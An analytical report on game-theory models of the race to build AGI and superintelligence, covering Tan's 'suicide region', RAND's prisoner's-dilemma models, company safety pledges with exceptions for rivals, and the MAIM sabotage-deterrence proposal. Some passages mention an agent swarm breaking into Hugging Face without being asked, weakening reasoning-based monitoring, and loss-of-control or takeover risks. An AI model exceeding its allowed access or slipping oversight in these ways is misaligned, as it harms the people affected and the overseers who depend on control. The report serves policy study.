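*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and µ and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus care builds the first AI, and the chance that it is safe equals that team's care. Success is worth 1, disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams. If nobody knows anyone's skill, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ exceeds en. Setting µ and e to 1 gives 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. If two teams learn both skill levels, the chance rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival takes less care to stay ahead. The model excludes enmity above 1, so a rival's success is never worse than a disaster.

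### Tan's suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the finance scholar David Tan concludes that once a race is under way, the size of the shared disaster does not affect whether rational players race. He first circulated the paper in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026.

His model has two players who can each deploy AGI. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, π the chance that the system is safe, and D the harm that each player suffers if it isn't. The first to deploy takes the whole prize and the other gets nothing, but a disaster hits both of them. Their expected payoffs are:

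- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

A player decides whether to lead or follow by comparing the two payoffs. Both contain the same disaster term, so it cancels, and the difference is πV − I. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

Suppose, using this report's own numbers, that V is 10, I is 1, π is 0.5 and D is 100. The leader expects 5 − 50 − 1 = −46 and the follower expects −50. Both players would rather lead, so both race, even though each expects a large loss.

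With these numbers, leading beats following whenever the prize, V, is above 2. But a player with no rival, who could get 0 by doing nothing, should deploy only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 102. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, because competition there makes players deploy something that isn't worth its risk.

If D rises to 1,000, the leader expects −496 and the follower −500. Leading is still better by 4, and it remains the better choice whenever V is above 2, but a player without a rival would now need a prize of 1,002 to justify deploying. A larger disaster therefore widens the suicide region without slowing anyone down. In the original example, even a player who deployed only when V was above 102 would deploy too early for the two players' combined interests. Both suffer the disaster, so their joint threshold is 202, and it would be higher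 if the model included the rest of the world.

Tan thinks this explains why the United States and China sped up their AI work in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he wrote that both governments are already in the suicide region. But he has no measurements of V, π or D that would place them there, and there are simpler explanations. For example, leaders who thought the warnings were exaggerated would also have sped up, because by their own estimates the race would have been worth the risk.

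### What waiting brings

Tan contrasts his race with a nuclear standoff in which one side considers a first strike. If π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, the attacker's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, the same as the leader's in the AI race. With the same numbers, a first strike is worthwhile only if V is above 102, so a larger D does deter an attack.

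The two models differ only in the payoff from waiting. A country that doesn't launch a nuclear attack gets 0, because a secure second strike also deters its enemy from attacking. A country that doesn't deploy AGI gets −50, because its rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system immediately. Tan's result depends on the rival being certain to do so.

The following calculations are this report's own. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if a player waits, and let restraint by both sides be worth 0. In the example, waiting is worth −50q and deploying is worth −46, so waiting is better if q is below 0.92. A player who thinks there is at least a 10 per cent chance that the rival will hold back should therefore wait.

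| Disaster D | Deploy now | Follow a rival who deploys | Wait if the rival's chance of deploying is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | −5 | 20% |
| 100 | −46 | −50 | 92% |
| 1,000 | −496 | −500 | 99.2% |

D cancels only when q is exactly 1. If there is any doubt about the rival, a larger disaster makes waiting more attractive.

Waiting can also make the eventual system safer. Tan assumes that π rises with time spent on safety research, but he compares leader and follower at the same moment, so his comparison gives the follower no benefit from delay. Suppose both sides wait until π reaches 0.75, and then the rival deploys first. The follower expects −25, which is better than the −46 it would expect from winning immediately.

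But q could be high, because it covers every rival and the whole time that one plans to wait. If a single rival has a 20 per cent chance of deploying each year, q passes 92 per cent in the twelfth year. With five rivals acting independently, q stays below 92 per cent only if each has less than about a 40 per cent chance of deploying during the whole wait. An endless pause among many competitors is therefore much harder to justify than a pause of a few years between two.

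Nobody has a good estimate of q for the United States and China. Wu's announcement suggests a high figure, as does Kluth's view that Beijing sees no way to ease off while it is slightly behind. Rendall and colleagues' judgment that China isn't yet set on building superintelligence suggests a lower one. In the example above, though, Chinese ambition alone would not justify racing, because China would have to be almost sure to deploy a system with an even chance of ruining China. An American who believes China would do this must think its leaders are either indifferent to the danger or just as certain that the United States will deploy.

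Doubt about q also changes the likely effect of warning shots, accidents serious enough to frighten everyone but small enough to survive. Tan expects them to have little effect on the race, because they only raise people's estimate of D, which cancels out, unless governments respond with new rules that change the payoffs. But if q is uncertain, such an accident makes each side more willing to wait, and may also persuade each that the other has become more cautious.

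### When restraint is stable

RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion from a similar model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives safety less attention. Exactly one of them will build AGI. The one that does receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of winning, but a country at the baseline pace has a smaller chance, x, against one that accelerates.

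If the rival keeps to the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. This gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating also lowers the country's payoff by c. When the gain is larger than c, accelerating is best whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger, neither country benefits from accelerating alone, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, which makes the game a Stag Hunt.

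The numbers used above to illustrate Tan's model fall well inside the hopeful range, so restraint would be stable in the RAND model. The prize has an expected value of 5, and the disaster an expected loss of 50. Leaving aside the cost of deploying, even a country that could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 100% by accelerating would gain only 2.5.

Tan replies that the RAND paper describes countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas in his model the race has already begun, so the rival accelerates by default. Despite this difference, in both models a country that is sure its rival will race should race as well. The models differ on whether it should be sure. q is higher once a race has started, but governments and companies decide again with every new system, and a rival that is racing today might still stop before deploying something it thinks could kill it.

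The RAND model also helps clarify the dispute over Chicken, which Abraham and colleagues consider unrealistic for AGI. In their model, c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country that holds back against a racing rival loses ground and gains no safety. They acknowledge that a second racer might add danger. If that added danger lowers a country's payoff by more than (0.5 − x)(A − B), its best reply to a racing rival is to hold back. In that case, the game is Chicken if c is small and Grace's thin ice if c is large. Much of the dispute over which game AI resembles is therefore about how much danger the second racer adds, which nobody has measured.

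In another version of the model, the countries choose a pace in every round until AGI arrives, and in the meantime they earn something from ordinary progress. Suppose the gain from accelerating alone still exceeds the loss by 9. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, countries that each commit to one pace will hold back only if restraint earns them at least 1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, restraint has to earn them at least 9 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer, at least while the gain still looks larger than the loss.

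Countries can also punish each other, for instance by agreeing to hold back until one accelerates, then racing permanently. This works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because a country that cheats then suffers the consequences for many rounds. It also requires that each country can see what the other is doing. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* describes a harsher game, in which each country's best policy is to sabotage the other and repeated play makes matters worse. Even in that game, adding a risk of catastrophe could create conditions for cooperation.

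Both Tan and the RAND researchers assume that the two countries are evenly matched. Roussel and colleagues drop that assumption in a preprint that has not yet gone through peer review. A country can pause, which removes the risk of catastrophe, or race, which carries a 15 per cent risk. Depending on the size of the lead, the advantage to the winner and the cost of losing control, they find four possible situations:

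- In harmony, both pause because catastrophe would be so costly.
- In pre-emption, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In trust, each would pause if it could count on the other to do so.
- In subversion, the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it.

The possibility of subversion complicates the case for the leader slowing down first. A leader that fears catastrophe may be right to pause even though its rival will use the pause to catch up. The rival's chance of succeeding depends on the gap in capability, which is one reason a country that is well ahead can be more cautious than one that is only just ahead.

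Roussel and colleagues accept that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited, but think they are improving because people increasingly see loss of control as damaging. Their evidence includes a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Public opinion can influence governments, but it is a poor measure of what American and Chinese leaders would give up, and it doesn't show whether either side trusts the other.

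### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail, so he looks for ways to change the payoffs. His first remedy is to require developers to post a large deposit before deployment, which they lose if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The deposit has to be payable before any disaster, because afterwards there might be nobody left to collect it. Only the leader would lose the deposit, so the loss wouldn't cancel out.

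Tan calculates that the deposit must be 2D, or 200 in the example, to make the leader as cautious as the two players' joint interest requires. He admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks the method would work better for smaller disasters, such as a power grid failure, and that a deposit below 2D would still help.

A deposit might help more than Tan suggests. By this report's arithmetic, a deposit just above 8 would deter deployment in the example, because it would push the leader's payoff from −46 to below the follower's −50. This assumes, as in Tan's equation, that the leader loses the deposit only if the AI is misaligned. He also describes the leader losing it for any uncertified deployment, in which case a deposit just above 4 would be enough. The full 200 is necessary only to deter deployment for every prize up to 202.

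Money is probably the lesser problem. Someone would have to hold deposits from both the United States and China and be able to keep them, and someone would have to certify that an AGI is safe, which nobody yet knows how to do. A country that expects to dominate the world may also consider the deposit a reasonable price, as Tan himself points out.

Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. Giving the follower a share makes leading less attractive and following more attractive. In the example, his formula requires a share of about 49.5 per cent to raise the racing threshold to the joint threshold of 202. For a prize of 10, a share just above 40 per cent would be enough, because the leader and follower would each expect −48 at exactly 40 per cent, and above that each would rather let the other go first.

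Tan suggests doing this through a windfall clause, an advance agreement to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. But the winner would have to keep the promise after gaining a decisive advantage, when by definition nobody could force it to. Profits are also easier to divide than power, so China might not feel much safer with 49.5 per cent of the revenue from an American superintelligence that could disarm it.

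Prize-sharing works better if the winner's advantage is smaller, because a winner that still needed its rival's markets, chips or goodwill would have a reason to share the prize. But coming second would also be less frightening, so the sharing clause would be less necessary. Prize-sharing is therefore least reliable in the winner-takes-all race that Tan designed it for.

He also recommends inspections, which would let both sides relax if each could verify that the other was years away from AGI. But he warns that if inspectors find one side about to deploy, the other may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals' skill can create the same danger, whereas Abraham and colleagues think cooperation is impossible to implement without verification. These conclusions are easier to reconcile if inspectors check whether each side is keeping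 to an agreed limit and reveal as little as possible about how close it is to winning. In practice, it may be hard to check compliance without also learning how close each side is.

### What people do in race exercises

Some researchers have had people act out the race in a tabletop game, Intelligence Rising. Usually four teams play governments and AI companies, such as the United States, China, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and a full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of the game's creators, said that attempts to make it much shorter had failed.

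At a session in Paris, twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played a version of the game set in 2026. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. But in 2024, facilitators looking back on 43 games reported that players often reached international agreements, though they had trouble making them robust.

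*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at RAND in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. Their advice also depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought was left. Their preference for a more aggressive response fits the models, in which a larger advantage for the winner makes racing more attractive. It also suggests that belief in a decisive advantage can speed up a race before anyone knows whether the belief is true.

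Two other tabletop games had opposite endings, according to someone who played in both. In one, an American government that was very worried about AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried government and had much less leverage, and the AI systems won easily. Both results fit a Stag Hunt, where caution on one side isn't enough, but two games are not much evidence.

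Exercises can show which arguments persuade people under pressure and which agreements they find hard to keep. But they are a poor guide to q, because officials playing for an afternoon don't have their own countries at stake, and many people play games to win. The designers also build in their own beliefs about how AI will develop and how rivals will react. In Paris, the moderator decided that a chip embargo made an invasion of Taiwan more likely.

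## The case for racing because someone else will build it

The players in Tan's basic model race because they want the prize. People who run AI companies more often say that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, and that the world will be safer if they build it first because they are more careful. Governments make a similar argument, based on which country is more democratic. If these premises are true, a developer who stays out on principle protects nobody and gives up any say in how the technology turns out.

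### From Altman's email to Anthropic's bet

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI that December. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

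Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls its decision to build it anyway "a calculated bet". The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably approach AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

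Amodei (2026) gives the fullest defence of the bet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the odds of disaster, unlike those of a dice roll, depend on how developers train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so a careful company can improve them. He also hopes to improve his rivals' practices through what he calls a Race to the Top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

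In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist explains that the company is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier (Pachocki, 2026). But he doesn't think greatly accelerating this research is the right collective action for researchers to take, which puts OpenAI in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the best reason to train much smarter models quickly is defence, since strong AI may be the only way to protect computer systems against other strong AI.

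### The saviour premium

Tan fits this reasoning into his model by dropping the assumption that both players' systems are equally likely to be safe. Let π_self be the chance of safety that a player gives its own system, and π_rival the chance it gives the rival's. The advantage of leading over following becomes

π_self × V − I + D × (π_self − π_rival).

The last term, which he calls the saviour premium, is the harm a player expects to prevent by deploying before a less careful rival does.

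Suppose the disaster is a loss of 100, the deployment cost is 1, and the chance of safety is 0.5 if a player leads and 0.4 if it follows. The premium is then 10. If the prize is worth nothing, the leader expects −51 and the follower −60, so a player with no interest in winning should still deploy a system that has an even chance of ruining everyone. Tan's formula gives a threshold of −18, so the player should deploy even if success left it up to 18 worse off.

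Here a larger disaster makes people hurry, whereas in the basic model the size of the disaster cancels out. If D is 1,000, a safety advantage of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to cover the cost of deployment. The people who fear AI most therefore have the strongest reason to race, if they think they are even slightly more careful than their competitors.

Most founders consider themselves more careful than their rivals. In Tan's reading, Amodei, Musk and Altman each justify their company's speed by saying it has a better approach to safety, and they can't all be right. He connects this with the unilateralist's curse, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues for situations in which any of several well-meaning people can act alone. The person who most overrates the benefits is the one who acts. Suppose five companies are equally careful, but each has a 40 per cent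 chance of overrating itself enough to race. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them races is 92 per cent.

### What it costs to enter

The saviour premium compares winning a race with losing it. Someone deciding whether to found a company, or whether a country should start a crash programme, also has to consider what would happen without the extra competitor. In this report's example, a lone rival would work slowly and have a 0.8 chance of producing a safe system, but a second entrant would make both rush.

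| | Chance that the AI is safe | Expected loss from disaster (D = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 0.8 | 20 |
| **Enter and win** | 0.5 | 50 |
| **Enter and lose** | 0.4 | 60 |

The premium of 10 is the difference between the last two rows. But entering the race reduces safety by 30 even if the entrant wins, and by 40 if it loses. Everyone would have been safer if the more careful developer had stayed out of the race, even though it was right that it was more careful.

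A defender of the companies would say that the first row is unrealistic because others would have raced anyway. That is a good reply if true. Suppose the chance of safety would be only 0.4 without the new entrant. Then entering and winning prevents an expected loss of 10, as long as the entrant doesn't make anyone else hurry. If it does, and this lowers the chances of safety in the last two rows to 0.45 and 0.35, entering reduces the danger only if the entrant has a better than even chance of winning, which at most one company can have.

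Amodei's Race to the Top offers a way around this condition, because a company that raises its rivals' standards does some good even if it loses. In the example, an entrant that was sure to lose would still help if it raised the winner's chance of safety above 0.4. So the dispute is largely about whether a careful competitor makes its rivals safer, faster or both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws the others into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better practices. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best practices are woefully inadequate. He also points out that on Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place.

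The history gives the critics some support. Altman wanted a counterweight to Google, and in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's management declared a "code red" and hurried to release its own chatbot. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, then announced xAI that July, partly as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Fear of somebody else's AI thus helped start three of the main American competitors. But nobody knows how fast Google would have moved alone, and its researchers had published the design behind today's language models in 2017, so other companies could have used it.

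The argument also gets stronger each time someone acts on it by entering the race. In 2015, when there were few serious competitors, a new one could make a big difference to the pace. A company that dropped out in 2026 would leave several others racing, so its staff can say more truthfully than Altman could that others will build the technology anyway.

### The national version

Governments mainly worry about who will be in charge after the race, and seldom claim to be more careful than their rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024 that people in Washington reportedly read with interest. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage and thought the survival of the free world was at stake. He also argued, in a passage Rendall and colleagues quote, that a healthy lead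 would help with safety, because the United States could "cash in" part of it during the most dangerous period and spend the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan in July 2025. On 24 November 2025 the president signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which he described as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order requires the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data into a platform for research with AI. This is much less than the commission wanted, since the stated aim is faster science and the order doesn't set up a project to build AGI.

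The companies make the national case too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party because AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and shift the balance of power among nations.

Fear of domination makes the case for racing stronger than it is in Tan's basic model, where a player who comes second to a safe AI loses only the prize. If living under the rival's rule were half as bad as the disaster, or −50, and the rival's system had an even chance of being safe, the follower would expect −75, while the leader would still expect −46 with a prize of 10. Waiting would then be better only if the chance that the rival will deploy were below about 61 per cent, compared with 92 per cent in the basic model. Someone who dreads Chinese rule that much should therefore race on much weaker evidence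 that China will deploy.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the assumptions that this view needs. AGI must be feasible soon, and whoever controls it must gain a decisive advantage. It must matter greatly who that is. Some other country must also be racing already, or be likely to. The paper adds three supporting arguments for racing, including that safe AGI would bring such large benefits that people should want it early, and that AI may soon speed up its own development.

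Their third supporting argument is that researchers can learn how to control advanced AI only by studying it, so slowing down would also slow the safety research meant to justify the slowdown. Pachocki offers some support by noting that two of OpenAI's main safety methods, training on human feedback and reading a model's written reasoning, grew out of work on making models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the need to study advanced models is why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. The need to study advanced models can therefore be a reason to speed up while models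 are too weak to be informative, and a reason to slow down once they are strong enough.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the national case for racing rests on an assumption that also makes racing dangerous. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. China would then understand it too. A Chinese leader who saw an American project nearing success would expect to be at America's mercy and would have a strong reason to attack first.

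It raises the other dangers in a similar way. A system strong enough to overpower China's armed forces would be extremely hard for Americans to stop if they lost control of it. If they kept control, a few officials or executives would command a system that no court or legislature could resist, which would undermine the democracy that racing is meant to defend. Katzke and Futerman concluded that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", another name for the Stag Hunt.

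Rendall and colleagues find the same weakness in Aschenbrenner's plan. He seemed to assume that China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could then either frighten China into accepting American safety rules or disarm the Chinese government with tolerable losses. He also assumed that the United States would care about safety once it was ahead, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does.

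Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing increases several risks. They list takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls an obedient system, preventive war, a series of shocks that leaves society unable to recover, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each follow instructions. They count a risk as catastrophic if it would kill at least 100 million people or be comparably bad. The five risks rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to address the others. For illustration, five independent risks of 5 per cent give about a 23 per cent chance of at least one happening. If racing doubled each risk, that chance would rise to about 41 per cent. A careful company's technical skill helps mainly against misaligned takeover and does little to prevent a war that starts because the company is about to succeed.

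They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Spies might steal the technology, for example, and the lead would then be brief. Advocates of racing can fairly answer that even a modest chance of permanent domination is worth great effort to avoid. But anyone who argues this can't then dismiss a modest chance of losing control of AI, which would be at least as permanent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they stress that a country's behaviour affects what its opponent does.

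### Is China racing?

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if they got ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". His first remark is a factual claim about China, but his second treats defeat as the worst possible outcome, so the risk of losing control of AI no longer affects the decision.

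There is little public evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they don't find China talking or acting in public as if it had that goal. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the government does and gain from policies that treat it as a race. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is consistent with Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion, because its main targets concern how widely industry and public services use AI.

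Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government appears to be. Alibaba has a plan for superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder has long described AGI as the company's goal. Public statements also can't prove what a secretive government is doing. A country that is behind and short of chips would have good reason to talk about cooperation while trying to catch up, and an American official who relied on such talk would take a large risk. In 1942 the Americans could not see that Germany was giving up on the bomb, and it is just as possible to miss that a rival is racing.

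American policy hasn't consistently followed from Bessent's premise either. The administration has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips, which are powerful enough for advanced AI work, to China under certain conditions. A government that believed nothing mattered except winning the race would be unlikely to allow this, and Rendall and colleagues take the decision as a sign that the United States isn't fully racing.

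The most worrying possibility is that Bessent's claim becomes true because people in Washington repeat it. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei had given it some grounds, because he wanted any slowdown to leave China behind and backed continued restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. A Chinese leader could reasonably take this as an offer to slow the race only if America wins it.

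### Safety promises with an exception for rivals

If a company exists because other developers are less careful, a promise to stop conflicts with its purpose, since stopping would leave AI development to them. The leading companies have changed their promises to account for this.

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training of more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. A footnote in the 2024 version of its policy allowed it to lower its requirements if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In April 2025 OpenAI similarly said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Before doing so, it would have to confirm that the danger had really changed, judge that the adjustment would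 not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This follows from the calculated bet, because a careful company that stops alone loses the money and talent it needs for safety research while the careless ones continue.

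If four companies are already running a risk, a fifth can truthfully say it adds little, but so can each of the other four. When several companies' rules contain exceptions like these, one careless developer can lead all the others to loosen their safeguards. OpenAI's conditions make this less likely, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them. An unconditional promise can also fail, because a company that expects to be ruined by keeping it may abandon it, as Anthropic did.

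Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This promise depends on his judgment about a question his own staff disagree about. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

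### From September to December 2026

Hubinger was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", Axios reports. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and the incident had made warnings like Coxon's harder to dismiss.

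Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He reported that OpenAI's main method of supervision, reading a model's written reasoning, was becoming less reliable as models improved. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place across the industry, but he did not announce that OpenAI would leave the frontier in the meantime.

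In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he thought that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July might be able to take over much of the internet. He asked first for outside evaluators inside every leading company, with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators come first because no company can trust a rival's promise to slow down without a way to check it.

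Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Trump rejected a slowdown the next day, using the same argument the companies had made for years, that they couldn't stop because others wouldn't.

Some critics objected to who was making the argument. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, agreed that commercial racing was making AI more dangerous. But Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he didn't think the industry should police itself. A slowdown usually suits whoever is ahead, which is a reason to let somebody else set the rules. But that doesn't show the danger is imaginary, and a leading company that wanted only to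 protect its position would have little reason to invite inspectors in.

Six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October at the company's invitation, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It has also stopped using a new frontier model to research more capable successors during the model's first 14 days, so that people can study it first. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters' observation that Anthropic's own wait is far shorter.

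These measures are a small test of Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead can be used to improve safety. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China, so Anthropic can delay that long once or twice and stay ahead. Delaying is much riskier against its American rivals. Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, and it has no obligation to wait while Anthropic works on security.

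Amodei presents the measures as experiments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so Anthropic could drop them as it dropped its earlier pledge. He accepts that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. In a January passage that the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood quotes, he wrote that competition would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks" (the risks of AI acting on its own) and that he saw legislation as the only solution. The law he proposes would let regulators block the training or release of models whose safety didn't keep pace with their capabilities. He hasn't said where the thresholds should be.

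Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei's proposal would give officials a kill switch without explaining who would restrain them. He also argued that rules only large companies could afford would protect those companies from competition. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down isn't enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Democrats will control the new Congress, which improves the chances of an AI law, but Trump can veto it.

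## The proposal to deter superintelligence projects by sabotage

An American law might slow American companies, but China could carry on. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* described a check on both countries that would need no law and, at first, no treaty. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that states will threaten to sabotage one another's attempts to build superintelligence, and that this threat can stop anyone from trying. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

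In Tan's race, a country that waits is certain to see its rival deploy. If the country could sabotage the rival's project, waiting would be much less frightening.

### The argument and the ladder

A rival's superintelligence endangers a state in two ways. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may gain a decisive advantage, and other states will have only its promise not to use that advantage. Hendrycks and his co-authors compared this gap in power to that between the Conquistadors and the Aztecs. If the rival loses control, the system threatens everyone. Chinese leaders therefore have a reason to stop an American project whether they think American safety research is excellent or hopeless, and American leaders have the same reason to stop a Chinese one. This is the best part of the argument because it doesn't depend on how likely misalignment is.

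The three authors expected governments to act in steps:

1. They spy on the rival's project to learn how far it has got.
2. They sabotage it covertly, for example by degrading a training run so that the model turns out worse.
3. They attack its data centres openly by cyber means.
4. They strike the data centres physically.
5. They threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting low gives the target a chance to back down. It also lets an attacker who isn't sure that mild measures will work try them first, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the essay gives its author's own view.)

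In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. They distinguish this from today's research, in which AI helps people. They think a recursion is the most likely way for one country to get far ahead of the others, and also a likely way for that country to lose control of its AI.

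Several measures are meant to keep the threats from escalating. Governments would tell each other what they would sabotage and how far they would go. They would accept inspections and build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. They would also avoid heavily fortifying their AI projects, because rivals might think a country burying its data centres was preparing a bid for dominance. The United States and the Soviet Union followed similar reasoning in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles.

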